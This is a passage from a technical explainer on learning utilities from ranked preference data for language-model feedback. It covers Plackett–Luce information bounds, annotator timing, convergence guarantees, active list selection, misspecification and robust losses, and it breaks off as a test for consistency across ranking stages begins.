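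Longer lists can add only so much information. Hajek and colleagues also derive a bound by supposing that an oracle reveals the annotator's noisy impression of each item, not just the order. With standard Gumbel noise, each impression carries one unit of Fisher information about the item's utility. The ranking is determined by these impressions, so it can't carry more information than they do.

When all utilities are equal, a ranking of K items carries 1 − H_K/K units of information per item, where H_K is the Kth harmonic number. That is 0.25 for a pair, 0.69 for a list of nine and 0.87 for a list of 32. Most of the possible gain therefore comes with lists much shorter than 1,024 items.

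### Information per answer read

If reading takes most of an annotator's time, the relevant comparison is between a ranking and the separate pairs the annotator could judge by reading the same number of answers. Ranking nine answers gives as much information as 12.3 pairwise comparisons when the answers have equal utilities. The same reading would cover only 4.5 separate pairs, so the ranking gives 2.7 times as much information.

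When all items have equal utility, a ranked list gives more information per item than a pairwise comparison: 1.6 times as much for lists of three, 1.9 times for four and 2.5 times for seven. The ratio can't exceed four, because a pairwise comparison already captures a quarter of the information in the annotator's impressions.

These figures depend on annotators judging long lists as carefully as pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options, because of limits on human memory and attention. When utilities are nearly equal, Fisher information falls with the square of the noise scale, so a nine-answer ranking would lose its advantage if its noise were 1.66 times as large as in a pairwise comparison. Limiting lists to seven answers lowers the advantage per answer read only from 2.7 to 2.5.

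### Information per minute

Ranking a list also takes time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people recruited online as they judged how positive single words were. In one task, participants picked the most positive word from a list and labelled it positive or negative. In the other, they ranked all the words and placed a bar between the positive and negative ones. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had data from 83 participants for picking and 63 for ranking.

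In both tasks, time grew roughly linearly with the number of words. Picking from K words took about 4.01 + 0.63K seconds, and ranking them took about −0.32 + 4.41K seconds. The following estimates combine these times with the exchange rate at equal utilities.

| Task | Seconds | Worth in independent pairs | Pairs' worth per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of 2 | 5.3 | 1 | 11.4 |
| Pick the best of 4 | 6.5 | 1.50 | 13.8 |
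| Pick the best of 9 | 9.7 | 1.78 | 11.0 |
| Rank 4 | 17.3 | 3.83 | 13.3 |
| Rank 9 | 39.4 | 12.3 | 18.8 |

A ranking of nine words carries 12.3 times as much information as one comparison, but only 1.65 times as much per minute. For four words, picking the best gives slightly more information per minute than ranking them all. The table doesn't account for the positive and negative labels, which took some of the time and also carry information.

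Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated the information gained per second when training a classifier to separate positive from negative words. Ranking ten words, the longest list they considered, was best. Picking was most efficient with three words. The best task depended on the interface, and with a different set of response times it was picking from two words.

They also simulated the whole training process, using people's scores for each word to generate the answers. To reach 75 per cent accuracy, the classifier needed 1,310 single labels, 468 picks from four words or 191 rankings of four words. At the average time per task, that is about 95 minutes for labels, 51 for picks and 55 for rankings. Compared with single labels, ranking cut the number of tasks by 85 per cent but the time by only 42 per cent, and picking was slightly faster than ranking.

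Single words take almost no time to read, so these results probably understate the value of ranking long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two answers, because they had to read a difficult query and both long answers carefully. At that speed, ranking four answers is more efficient than comparing separate pairs if it takes less than 27 minutes, and ranking nine is more efficient if it takes less than 86 minutes. If ordering the answers took no time beyond the reading, ranking nine would take about 31 minutes.

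Letting the same annotators also mark the passages they disliked raised the average time by only 9 per cent, to 455 seconds. Each task then yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, because the researchers created an extra pair for each disliked passage. Each pair therefore took much less time to collect, but as with the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine, the number of pairs doesn't measure how much independent information they contain.

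### What agreement between annotators reveals

The exchange rate compares rankings with pairs, but the information in a single pair depends on how often annotators disagree. Researchers often report agreement as a kappa coefficient, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) reports that kappa is typically around 0.3 when people compare machine translations in pairs.

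Under the softmax model, the average Fisher information of a comparison can be calculated from kappa. If each of two annotators prefers the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). Ignoring ties, they would agree half the time by chance, so kappa is 1 − 4p(1 − p). The Fisher information of a comparison is p(1 − p), so the average is (1 − kappa)/4. A kappa of 0.3 corresponds to 0.175 units, or 70 per cent of the maximum.

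Comparisons with low agreement can therefore still be useful for estimating utilities, provided that annotators have the same utilities and differ only through noise. Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that annotators were careless. In the translation study, raters had a lower kappa than usual in three of four conditions, but they missed only one of 40 deliberately bad translations when judging whole documents and five of 128 when judging sentences.

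### Language models as annotators

A language model can rank a list in only slightly more time than it takes to select from it. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025), a model judged about 2.6 million combinations of a search query and a document. Grading the documents one at a time took 52 hours. Selecting documents from lists took 6.1 hours, and ranking the lists took 6.9, or 13 per cent longer. For people judging four words, by contrast, ranking took more than two and a half times as long as picking.

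*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compares a single ranking of 15 test cases with all 105 pairwise comparisons. The ranking took 98 seconds and cost 2 cents, while the comparisons took 2,545 seconds and cost 47 cents. When all utilities are equal, a ranking of 15 items carries as much information as 23.4 independent comparisons, so the 105 comparisons should have carried about 4.5 times as much as the ranking if they had been independent.

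The 105 pairwise comparisons brought no visible improvement over the single ranking. The order from the ranking had a correlation of 0.864 with the reference order, and the order from the pairs had 0.854. With only 15 test cases, a difference this small could easily be chance. If the model makes the same mistake about a test case every time it appears, the 105 comparisons are far from independent, and asking in pairs mostly repeats the errors already in the ranking.

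## How fast the estimates converge

With 1,000 rankings of answers A, B and C, the full-ranking estimator typically misses the utility gap between A and C by 0.068. Cutting that error to 0.01 would take about 46,000 rankings, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings. This calculation assumes that every ranking covers the same three answers. Convergence is harder to prove when new items keep arriving, when utilities depend on thousands of features, or when a learner chooses each list after seeing earlier results.

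### A fixed set of items

Classical maximum likelihood theory shows that, for a fixed set of items, the estimated utilities converge to the true ones as rankings accumulate. This requires that the lists are independent and follow the Plackett–Luce model, the true utilities are finite, and the comparison graph is connected. Under these conditions, the average log-likelihood per ranking converges to its expected value, which has its only peak at the true utilities. Both functions are concave, so the average can't have a separate peak far from the true utilities.

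Close to the peak, the log-likelihood looks like a parabola, and the estimation error is roughly the slope at the true utilities divided by the curvature. The slope adds up many independent terms that average zero, so it approximately follows a normal distribution, and so does the error. Zhu and colleagues give the result for a model with features:

√n × (estimate − truth) → normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance I⁻¹

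Here n is the number of rankings and I is the Fisher information matrix of one ranking. For A, B and C, with C's utility fixed at 0, the matrix has diagonal entries of 0.322 and 0.363 and off-diagonal entries of −0.195. Dividing its inverse by n gives variances of 4.60/n for the estimated utility gap between A and C, 4.08/n for B and C, and 3.74/n for A and B. With 1,000 rankings, about 95 per cent of estimates of the gap between A and C fall within 0.13 of the true value, 1.39.

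The theorem describes a limit but doesn't specify how many rankings are enough to get close to it. With any finite number of rankings, there is also some chance that no finite estimate exists, which makes the average error infinite. Guarantees for finite samples avoid this by limiting the range of the utilities.

### A growing set of items

The classical theory also no longer holds when the number of unknown utilities grows along with the data. Hajek and colleagues give the example of a Netflix dataset in which 480,189 users rated 17,770 films, but the average user rated only 209. They study n items with utilities between −b and b, where each annotator ranks a different short list. They measure the amount of data by N, the total number of times items appear in the lists, so a hundred lists of nine items give N = 900.

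The error depends on N and on how the lists overlap. In their comparison graph, a list of k items adds 1/(k−1) to the weight of the edge between every two items on it, so the edges at each item add up to the number of lists that include it. The graph's spectral gap, λ₂, measures its weakest connection. To calculate it, give each item a number x(i) so that the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. λ₂ is the smallest possible value of

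sum over all pairs of items of (edge weight) × (x(i) − x(j))²

If two groups of items never share a list, x can be constant within each group but differ between them, and the sum is still zero. If only a few lists link the groups, λ₂ is small, and the data barely determine how the utilities in one group compare with those in the other.

Suppose annotators rank six answers in 200 lists of three. If every possible trio appears equally often, λ₂ is 120. If half the lists contain only the first three answers and half only the last three, with ten extra comparisons between the same two answers, one from each group, λ₂ falls to 6.1. Hajek and colleagues' version of the Cramér–Rao bound puts the total squared error at no less than 0.11 for the even design and 0.49 for the divided one, even though the divided design uses slightly more data.

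They also prove that the full-ranking estimator does nearly as well as such bounds allow when the graph has no weak links. With high probability,

total error ≤ C × √(N log n) / λ₂

The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors, and C depends on b. For lists of three or more, the exact formula subtracts a correction from λ₂, which matters when data are sparse. The proof bounds the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood. The slope at the true utilities is at most about √(N log n), because each stage adds a random step that averages zero and the steps mostly cancel. The curvature is at least proportional to λ₂ in every direction that changes the utility gaps. Because the slope is small and the curvature is large, the peak must be close to the true utilities.

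If the analyst assigns items to lists at random, λ₂ is about N/n, and the typical error per item is at most a constant times √(n log n / N). About n log n appearances are therefore enough, up to a constant factor. For 1,024 items, n log n is about 7,100 appearances, or 790 lists of nine. With fewer than order n appearances, no method can estimate the utilities reliably, however the analyst assigns the items. The logarithm arises partly because random assignment misses some items. After n random appearances, about 37 per cent of the items have not appeared, and it takes about n log n appearances for nearly all of them to appear at least once.

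The length of the lists affects the bound only through N, so a list of nine counts as much as four or five separate pairs, up to a constant. Hajek and colleagues prove the same rate for splitting each list into all its pairs and for splitting it into disjoint pairs. The fourfold and sixfold differences in their simulation don't appear in the rate because they are absorbed into the constant C.

C is much too large to use for planning a study. For 128 full rankings of 1,024 items with utilities between −2 and 2, the formula allows a typical error of more than 30,000 per item, but the typical error in the simulation was about 0.09. The full-ranking estimator is also more efficient than the all-pairs split, even though the constant in its upper bound is about 11 times larger. The difference in constants may only reflect a tighter proof for the all-pairs split.

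### Uneven lists and the largest error

A small mean squared error still allows a few estimates to be far off. If one of 1,024 estimates is wrong by 3 and the rest are exact, the mean squared error is less than 0.01, but the analyst may pick the wrong item as the best. Han and Xu prove a stronger property, uniform consistency, which means the largest error in any estimate converges to zero as the number of items grows. They also prove that the estimates are approximately normal, under additional conditions on how evenly the lists cover the items.

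Most earlier theory assumed lists of equal length. Han and Xu allow the lengths to vary and some items to appear much more often than others. Their results apply to the full likelihood, likelihoods that use only part of each ranking (such as the first choice), and a quasi-likelihood built from pairs.

Their conditions concern how well connected a given comparison graph is, so the lists don't have to be random. For the several random designs they check, the conditions allow data that are about as sparse as possible. In one of these designs, the items fall into groups, and lists within a group can be more common than lists that cross between groups.

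Longer lists can also cause the errors in two items' estimated utilities to be correlated. If annotators compare random pairs from 100 items, only about 1 per cent of the comparisons that include one item also include a given other item. If they rank random lists of 50, about half of the lists that include the first item also include the second, and this share doesn't shrink as more annotators take part. An analyst who wants a confidence interval for the gap between the two utilities must account for any correlation.

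### Utilities that depend on features

When utility is a weighted sum of d features, the only unknowns are the d weights, however many answers annotators rank. Zhu and colleagues prove guarantees for this case. They limit the size of the features and weights, which also limits how much the utilities of two answers can differ.

They measure the error in a data-weighted norm. For every pair of answers that annotators saw together, take the difference between the estimated and the true utility gap. The norm is the square root of the average squared difference. With n pairwise comparisons, it satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a small term for regularisation:

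error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and twice as many features raise it by a factor of about 1.4.

The number γ is the smallest Fisher information a single comparison could have, which is p(1 − p) for the two most unequal answers possible. If the largest gap is 2, γ is 0.105. If it is 10, γ is 0.000045 and the bound is about 2,300 times larger, so the same guarantee takes more than five million times as many comparisons. The bound grows exponentially with the range of utilities because the proof treats every comparison as the least informative one possible. The large-sample formula uses the actual gaps and is much less pessimistic when most answers are close in quality.

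Zhu and colleagues' bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of K⁴ inside the square root. Longer lists can't really require more rankings, because an analyst could keep two randomly chosen answers from each ranking and discard the rest, which leaves ordinary pairwise comparisons. Taken literally, though, the bound means the analyst would need 410 times as many rankings of nine answers as comparisons of two. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound without the K⁴ for rankings split into all their pairs, but it doesn't improve with longer lists either.

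These results require utilities that are linear in the unknown coefficients. For other reward functions, such as a neural network whose layers are all trained, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. They leave removing it as an open problem.

### A small error and a bad choice

When the data-weighted error is small, the estimated utility gaps are accurate for the kinds of pairs that annotators compared. But developers use the estimates to pick the best answer, which may be of a kind that annotators rarely or never saw. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four answers, in which the true coefficients of the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1. Annotators compare W with X in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and X with Y in the other.

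| Answer | Features | True utility | Estimated utility if X beats Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| X | 1, 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Z is the best answer. The many comparisons of W and X determine the second coefficient precisely, but the first depends entirely on the single comparison of X with Y. X wins that comparison 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising with the first coefficient, and only the limit on the size of the coefficients stops the estimate at about 1.36. W then looks best, but choosing it gives 1 unit less utility than choosing Z.

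Further comparisons of W and X don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which always picks the answer with the highest estimated utility, falls short by at least 0.1 on average. The shortfall approaches 0.27 as the sample grows. The data-weighted error still converges to zero, because the wrong coefficient affects only one of the n comparisons. That coefficient contributes 0.075 to this error when n is 1,000 and 0.0075 when n is 100,000.

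Their remedy is a pessimistic version of the estimator:

1. Collect all the coefficients that lie within the error bound of the estimate. With high probability, this set contains the true ones.
2. For each possible choice of answers, find the lowest utility that any coefficients in the set would give it, relative to a fixed reference.
3. Make the choice for which this lowest utility is highest.

With Y as the reference, the lowest utility for W is at most −0.9, because the set contains the true coefficients. Z's utility depends only on the second coefficient, so its lowest value rises towards 0.1 and the pessimistic method eventually picks Z. Zhu and colleagues prove that the method's shortfall in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best answers, and poor coverage of bad answers does no harm. In a simulation of this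 example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the ordinary estimate converged in the data-weighted norm but kept producing bad choices, while the pessimistic method's shortfall shrank towards zero.

Ranked lists can prevent the problem if they put the answers that need comparing in the same list. If annotators ranked W, X, Y and Z in one list, every ranking would compare Z with W. Longer lists containing only answers like W and X would fail in the same way as pairs.

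Developers can't calculate the worst case exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect, because it keeps a language model close to the kinds of answers in the data. They also relate their example to overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training raises a model's scores.

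### Choosing lists during learning

A learner that chooses the lists can ask for comparisons missing from its data. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) studies a learner that receives a random prompt in each round and selects up to K answers for an annotator to rank. Rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and utility is a weighted sum of d features. After T rounds the learner picks an answer for each prompt, and its loss is the average difference in utility between the best answers and the ones it picks.

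The M-AUPO algorithm chooses lists with high average uncertainty. In the version that splits rankings into pairs, the value of comparing two answers is the uncertainty about their utility gap multiplied by p(1 − p), the Fisher information of the comparison at the current estimates. A list's score is the total value of its pairs divided by its number of answers. M-AUPO starts with the most valuable pair, then keeps adding the answer that raises the score most. It stops at K answers, or earlier if every remaining answer would lower the score.

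If every list has K answers and T is large, the loss is at most of order

d / √(KT)

apart from logarithmic factors. Lists twice as long therefore need half as many rounds for the same guarantee. The total number of answers that annotators read stays the same. Earlier bounds for ranked lists, including Zhu and colleagues', grew with K², or even K³, so they gave no reason to prefer lists to pairs.

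The main term of the bound also avoids exponential dependence on the range of utilities. Lee and colleagues' proof sets aside the rounds in which the learner is still very uncertain. In the other rounds, the true gap between the best answer and the learner's choice is at most 1, so comparing the two would be informative. The exponential factor remains only in a second term, which shrinks faster, as 1/T.

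That second term can dominate for a very long time. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, with five features and lists of five, the main term would overtake it after about 20 million rounds for the splitting version and 8 trillion for the full-likelihood version, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem supports using longer lists in the long run, but it can't explain the simulation's results, because the simulation lasted only 200 rounds.

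Lee and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a loss below order d / (K√T). The two bounds differ by a factor of √K, so ranking nine answers instead of two might reduce the loss by a factor of 2.1 or 4.5. The smaller figure is more plausible, because the Fisher information in a ranking grows only in proportion to K.

### Splitting against the full likelihood

The simulation used 100 prompts with 100 possible answers each. Longer lists reduced the loss for both versions of M-AUPO, with K ranging from 2 to 10. The table gives the losses after 200 rounds for K = 5, averaged over 20 runs.

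| Way of choosing the list | Full likelihood | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe, which treats each prompt separately | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| The answer that looks best and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Five random answers | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Splitting rankings into pairs did better in every row, although the full-ranking estimator is more efficient in large samples. The two results are compatible because the efficiency theorem is about estimators that maximise a likelihood over all the data, whereas Lee and colleagues' learner makes a single pass, adjusting its coefficients once for each stage or pair. Because it never returns to earlier rankings, the amount of computation per round stays constant.

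The full-likelihood version of M-AUPO also chooses its lists less accurately. Its uncertainty score is an average over possible rankings, and the program estimates that average from five random rankings, while the splitting version calculates its score exactly. Lee and colleagues attribute splitting's advantage to this difference. Splitting also counts a list of five as ten comparisons, although the list carries only as much information as 5.4 comparisons. This overcounting reduces the influence of the starting values, which may help in a short run.

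Some of the difference is probably chance. The losses in the second row of the table differ by 0.01, even though the learner compares only two answers there and the two likelihoods are identical for pairs. The expected advantage of the full likelihood is also small. For lists of five equally good answers, the all-pairs split has an efficiency of 0.92, so its typical error is 4 per cent larger. An analyst who can refit the model to all the rankings should still expect slightly better estimates from the full likelihood, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. A learner that needs quick updates loses little accuracy by splitting the rankings into pairs. With K = 10, 200 rounds took 1.3 seconds with splitting and 6.9 seconds with the full likelihood.

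Lee and colleagues then tested M-AUPO on 5,000 prompts from the TREC-DL dataset, with 100 answers each, and 5,000 from Nectar, with seven each. A language model supplied 2,048 features for each answer, and an existing reward model replaced the annotators. Longer lists again reduced the loss over 20,000 rounds. With K = 3, M-AUPO's rescaled loss was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on Nectar, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for random lists. These experiments used only splitting, so they don't show how the full likelihood would have performed.

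When M-AUPO could show all seven Nectar answers, it selected 4.8 on average, because adding more would have lowered the average uncertainty.

### Designing lists in advance

DopeWolfe, one of the methods in the table, comes from research on optimal design, the study of which comparisons to collect. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region where the true coefficients probably lie. A hundred answers can form about 75 million lists of five, which is too many to search easily, so DopeWolfe searches random samples of them.

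In Lee and colleagues' simulation, DopeWolfe slightly outperformed M-AUPO when there was only one prompt, but it did badly when there were many because it can't apply what it learns from one prompt to another. It was also slow, taking 331 seconds for 200 rounds with lists of ten. Its losses fell as the lists grew longer, even though its theoretical bound gets worse, which suggests that the bound is loose.

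A learner can also ask fewer questions by skipping those whose answers it can predict. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, keep a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for a sequence of actions, and the functions in the set nearly agree, any of them can supply it. Otherwise, annotators compare the sequence several times with a fixed reference sequence, and the set shrinks.

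Wang and colleagues show that the number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward function might be and how accurate the rewards must be. It doesn't grow with the number of sequences the algorithm tries. For rewards that are linear in d features, it grows roughly with d². They assume that the analyst knows the form of the noise, and they prove that identifying the best policy can be impossible without this knowledge.

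### Finding only the best item

A learner doesn't need to estimate every utility to find the best item. Saha and Gopalan's earlier result gives the number of lists needed in the worst case, when strong competitors are almost as good as the best item. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) shows how many fewer lists are needed when the best item stands out.

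Scale the weights so that the best item has weight 1, and let Δ(i) be the difference between 1 and the weight of item i. If annotators name only the winner of each list of k items, the number of lists that their algorithm needs is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

(W/k) × (sum of 1/Δ(i)² over all the other items)

W is the total weight of the k heaviest items. When all the items have nearly equal weight, W is close to k and longer lists don't help, which matches the worst-case result. When one item dominates, W is close to 1, and lists of k items reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of up to k.

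For example, suppose there are 100 items and each list has five. If every item but the best has weight 0.99, the expression is about 980,000. If the others have weight 0.01, it is about 21. The algorithm adapts to the difference without knowing the weights. In each phase, it finds a good reference item, includes it in lists that together cover all the remaining items, and eliminates those that clearly lose to it. The standard gets stricter with each phase.

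Having annotators rank the top m items in each list, instead of naming only the best, cuts the number of lists needed by a factor of up to m. In simulations with lists of five, doubling m roughly halved the number. The saving is limited because the learner has to show every item at least once, which takes n/k lists for n items in lists of k. When the best item is much better than the rest, the number of lists needed is already close to that minimum, so asking annotators to rank more items saves little.

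## When rankings do not follow the softmax model

All the guarantees so far assume that annotators' rankings follow the softmax model. When they don't, the full-ranking estimator usually still converges, but possibly to the wrong utilities. Its limit is the Plackett–Luce distribution closest to the real one, where distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all rankings of P(ranking) × log(P(ranking) / Q(ranking))

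P is how often annotators return a given ranking, and Q is the probability the model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In a large dataset, the average log-likelihood per ranking is close to the sum of P × log Q over all possible rankings. This sum equals minus the divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the utilities, so maximising the likelihood minimises the divergence.

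*The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) gives an example with three options whose utilities are 2.22, 1.11 and 0. The noise is normal, with the same variance as standard Gumbel noise. The softmax model's estimates converge to 2.33, 1.30 and 0 when it is fitted to first choices alone, and to 1.97, 0.95 and 0 when it is fitted to whole rankings. The fit to first choices still reproduces how often each option comes first. The fit to whole rankings predicts that the weakest option comes first 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with the true figure of 6.7 per cent.

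If the analyst splits the same rankings into all their pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model, the estimates converge to 2.04, 1.02 and 0. The middle option is correctly placed exactly halfway between the others. The gaps are 8 per cent too small, but rankings can't determine the unit of utility anyway.

When rankings don't follow the softmax model, collecting more data doesn't reduce the resulting errors in the estimated utilities, and confidence intervals shrink around the wrong values. The values that the estimates converge to also depend on which lists annotators see, so two teams that show the same answers in different combinations can end up with different utilities.

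### Near-duplicate items

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half, so the car and the bus have equal weights. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The softmax model keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, so it gives each of the three options a third of the trips. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

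The model fails because the same noise affects the utilities of both buses. Rain, or a wish to read on the way to work, makes both more attractive, so a commuter who ranks all three options never puts the car between the buses.

If the four possible orders are equally common and each bus has a weight of 1, the car's estimated weight is 2 using only first choices, 1 using the rankings split into all pairs, and 0.78 using the full-ranking estimator. The all-pairs estimate predicts every pairwise choice correctly but not the first choices, and the full-ranking estimate predicts neither correctly.

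Splitting also fails if the copies differ slightly. Suppose the red bus always arrives a minute after the blue one, so the commuter always ranks it just below the blue bus but still drives half the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the pairs then predicts that the commuter prefers the blue bus to the car 68 per cent of the time and the red bus to the car 32 per cent of the time, when both figures should be 50 per cent.

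Independent noise also implies that a single ranking could supply repeated comparisons of the same two answers. Disjoint pairs in a Plackett–Luce ranking give independent results, so a researcher could put four copies each of answers A and B into one list and get four independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues show that, in theory, lists of K items could therefore cut the number of queries their algorithm needs by a factor proportional to K.

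They suspect that this saving is an artefact of the model, because a person is unlikely to judge each pair of copies independently. If A's weight is twice B's, four independent judgements would all agree only 21 per cent of the time. A real annotator would almost certainly rank all the copies of one answer above all the copies of the other, so the list would contain only one comparison. Similar answers sampled from the same language model probably cause a milder form of this overcounting.

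Economists deal with near-duplicates by letting the noise be correlated. The nested logit model sorts items into groups, such as buses, whose members share some of their noise. *A Discrete Choice Model for Ordered Alternatives* (Small, 1987) develops a version for options that lie along a line, in which close neighbours have correlated noise. The rank-ordered probit command in the statistics package Stata drops the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives and estimates the correlations between normally distributed noise terms.

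These models need more data and computation. With nine items, an unrestricted probit model has 35 variances and correlations to estimate as well as eight utility gaps. Developers with one list per prompt can't estimate that many numbers separately for each prompt. Removing near-copies before annotators see the list is simpler.

### Less care further down the list

Annotators may choose their favourite carefully and then rush through the rest. In 1982, Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin found that their estimates changed as they used more of each ranking. They suggested adding one place at a time and stopping when the coefficients for the next place differ significantly from the earlier ones.

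Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight mobile phone options. The estimated coefficients shrank towards zero as they included lower places, as if the noise grew from one stage to the next. They proposed a model with a separate scale s(m) for each stage m:

P(i chosen at stage m) = exp(s(m) × u(i)) / sum of exp(s(m) × u(j)) over the remaining items j

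The scale of the first stage is fixed at 1, and a smaller scale means noisier choices. Suppose s(2) is 0.5 in the running example. After choosing A, annotators put B above C with odds of 1.41 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The full-ranking estimator converges to weights of 2.98, 1.56 and 1, and the all-pairs split converges to 3.16, 1.65 and 1. Both underestimate the gaps between utilities because both use the noisier second-stage choices. First choices alone still give weights of 4, 2 and 1, as does the full likelihood if the analyst also estimates s(2).

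A separate scale isn't enough if people change their criteria as they go down the list. *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (2023) cites long-standing evidence that they do, either because their preferences really differ or because they tire of making decisions. A parent might choose a first school for its teaching and a fourth for its distance from home. Each stage then needs its own coefficients, so a school no longer has a single utility.

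In one experiment, 202 people ranked seven fruit products, knowing that they might have to buy one. The coefficients for their first and second choices differed significantly. But six of the seven were pomegranate products, including three whole fresh fruits, so noise shared among similar products could explain some of the difference.

Yan and Yoo show that assuming the wrong noise distribution can also make people seem less careful than they are. They simulated people who form one noisy impression of each option and sort the impressions without mistakes. With 500 people ranking three options, a test for differences between stages should wrongly find one in 5 per cent of datasets. It did so when the noise was Gumbel, but with normal noise it found one in 78 per cent. The estimated scale of the second stage averaged 0.67, even though people took as much care in that stage as in the first.

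With five options, the estimated scales fell to 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 at the second, third and fourth stages. Yan and Yoo found the same pattern in synthetic data based on a real survey about electricity suppliers. The true value people placed on a well-known supplier was 1.06, but with normal noise, the estimate was 1.15 from first choices, 1.01 from the first two stages and 0.92 from all three.

Shrinking estimates are therefore weak evidence of carelessness. They do show that the softmax model does not fit the rankings, and using only the top stages is a reasonable precaution if the analyst mainly wants to predict first choices. But this makes weaker answers harder to compare, because first choices provide little information about them.

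### Rankings built from the worst upward

Some annotators may start by discarding the worst answer. Yan and Yoo mention earlier research on whether people choose items in order from the top. Some surveys instead have respondents pick the best option, then the worst of the rest.

Suppose annotators eliminate answers one at a time, choosing each answer with probability proportional to one divided by its weight. This is equivalent to the mirrored Gumbel noise described earlier, which gives every pair the same probabilities as the softmax model. The all-pairs split depends only on these probabilities, so it still converges to 4, 2 and 1.

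The full-ranking estimator converges to weights of about 3.67, 1.85 and 1. We can check this by reading each list from the top and counting how often annotators choose A from the items still available. A comes first in 64 of the 105 rankings and second in 26, a total of 90. The fitted weights give expected counts of 59.1 for first choices of A, 23.6 for second choices after B, and 7.3 for second choices after C, which also total 90. The counts for B and C match too. The divergence from the real distribution is 0.0254 with these weights and 0.0264 with the true ones, so the true utilities fit slightly worse.

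The full-ranking estimator is efficient because it treats last place as stronger evidence than first place. When annotators rank from the worst item up, first place is the stronger evidence, so the estimator gives the most weight to the wrong end of the list.

With 1,000 rankings that do follow the softmax model, splitting adds only 0.001 to the standard error of the gap between A and C. Splitting protects against a much larger error when annotators work from the worst upward. In that case, the full-ranking estimate of the gap is too small by 0.086, however many rankings they provide.

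Both the drawback and the benefit of splitting grow with the length of the list. For nine answers of nearly equal utility, splitting raises standard errors by about 7 per cent under the softmax model. With worst-first rankings, the full-ranking estimator shrinks every gap by about 21 per cent.

The all-pairs split is therefore the safer choice when an analyst doesn't know whether annotators rank from the best item down or from the worst item up. It doesn't protect against near-duplicate items or careless annotators, because both change the pairwise probabilities.

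### Corrupted labels

Some rankings don't reflect anyone's preferences, for instance when an annotator clicks at random. In the running example, if one ranking in ten is random, the full-ranking estimator converges to weights of 3.39, 1.85 and 1. The all-pairs split gives almost the same result, since random rankings contain random pairs.

The robust loss of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, guards against worst-case errors in the labels. Previous robust methods mostly allowed for changes in which prompts or pairs appear in the data, whereas Wu and colleagues keep the prompt and answers fixed and assume only the ranking may be wrong. They start from a distribution that gives the observed ranking a probability of 1. An imaginary adversary can then move up to a share ρ of this probability to other rankings, and training minimises the loss for the adversary's most damaging choice.

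The adversary increases the loss most by moving the whole share ρ to the reverse of the model's order. Suppose the model scores A, B and C at 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the observed ranking is BAC, and ρ is 0.1. The ordinary loss is −log(24/105), or 1.48, for the observed ranking and 3.04 for the worst ranking, CBA. The robust loss puts 90 per cent of the weight on the observed ranking and 10 per cent on the worst, which gives 1.63.

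If the lists are fixed in advance and the scores are linear in the model's parameters, the robust loss is convex. Wu and colleagues prove that training gets within ε of the lowest possible loss after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². When the language model generates its own lists during training, the problem is no longer convex, and they prove only that training approaches a point where small changes bring little improvement.

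In experiments, the robust loss largely preserved performance when labels were clean and helped most when errors severely affected the top places. It also made longer lists more reliable when a reward model did the ranking.

But this method doesn't recover the true utilities. If every label in the running example is clean and ρ is 0.1, the estimates converge to weights of 2.55, 1.72 and 1, which shrinks the gap between A and C by about a third. That may suit a developer who fears confident mistakes, but it makes the method a poor measure of strength of preference.

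An analyst who wants the utilities can model the random rankings directly, giving each ranking of K answers the probability

(1 − ε) × P(ranking) + ε / K!

Here ε is the share of random rankings, and the analyst estimates it along with the utilities. If the errors are uniformly random, this recovers weights of 4, 2 and 1. However, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, and the estimates will be biased if annotators repeatedly make the same mistakes.

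### Comparing upper and lower stages

Analysts can check the softmax model with the lists they already have. Under the model, every stage has the same utilities, so estimates from different stages should differ only by chance. The test has four steps:

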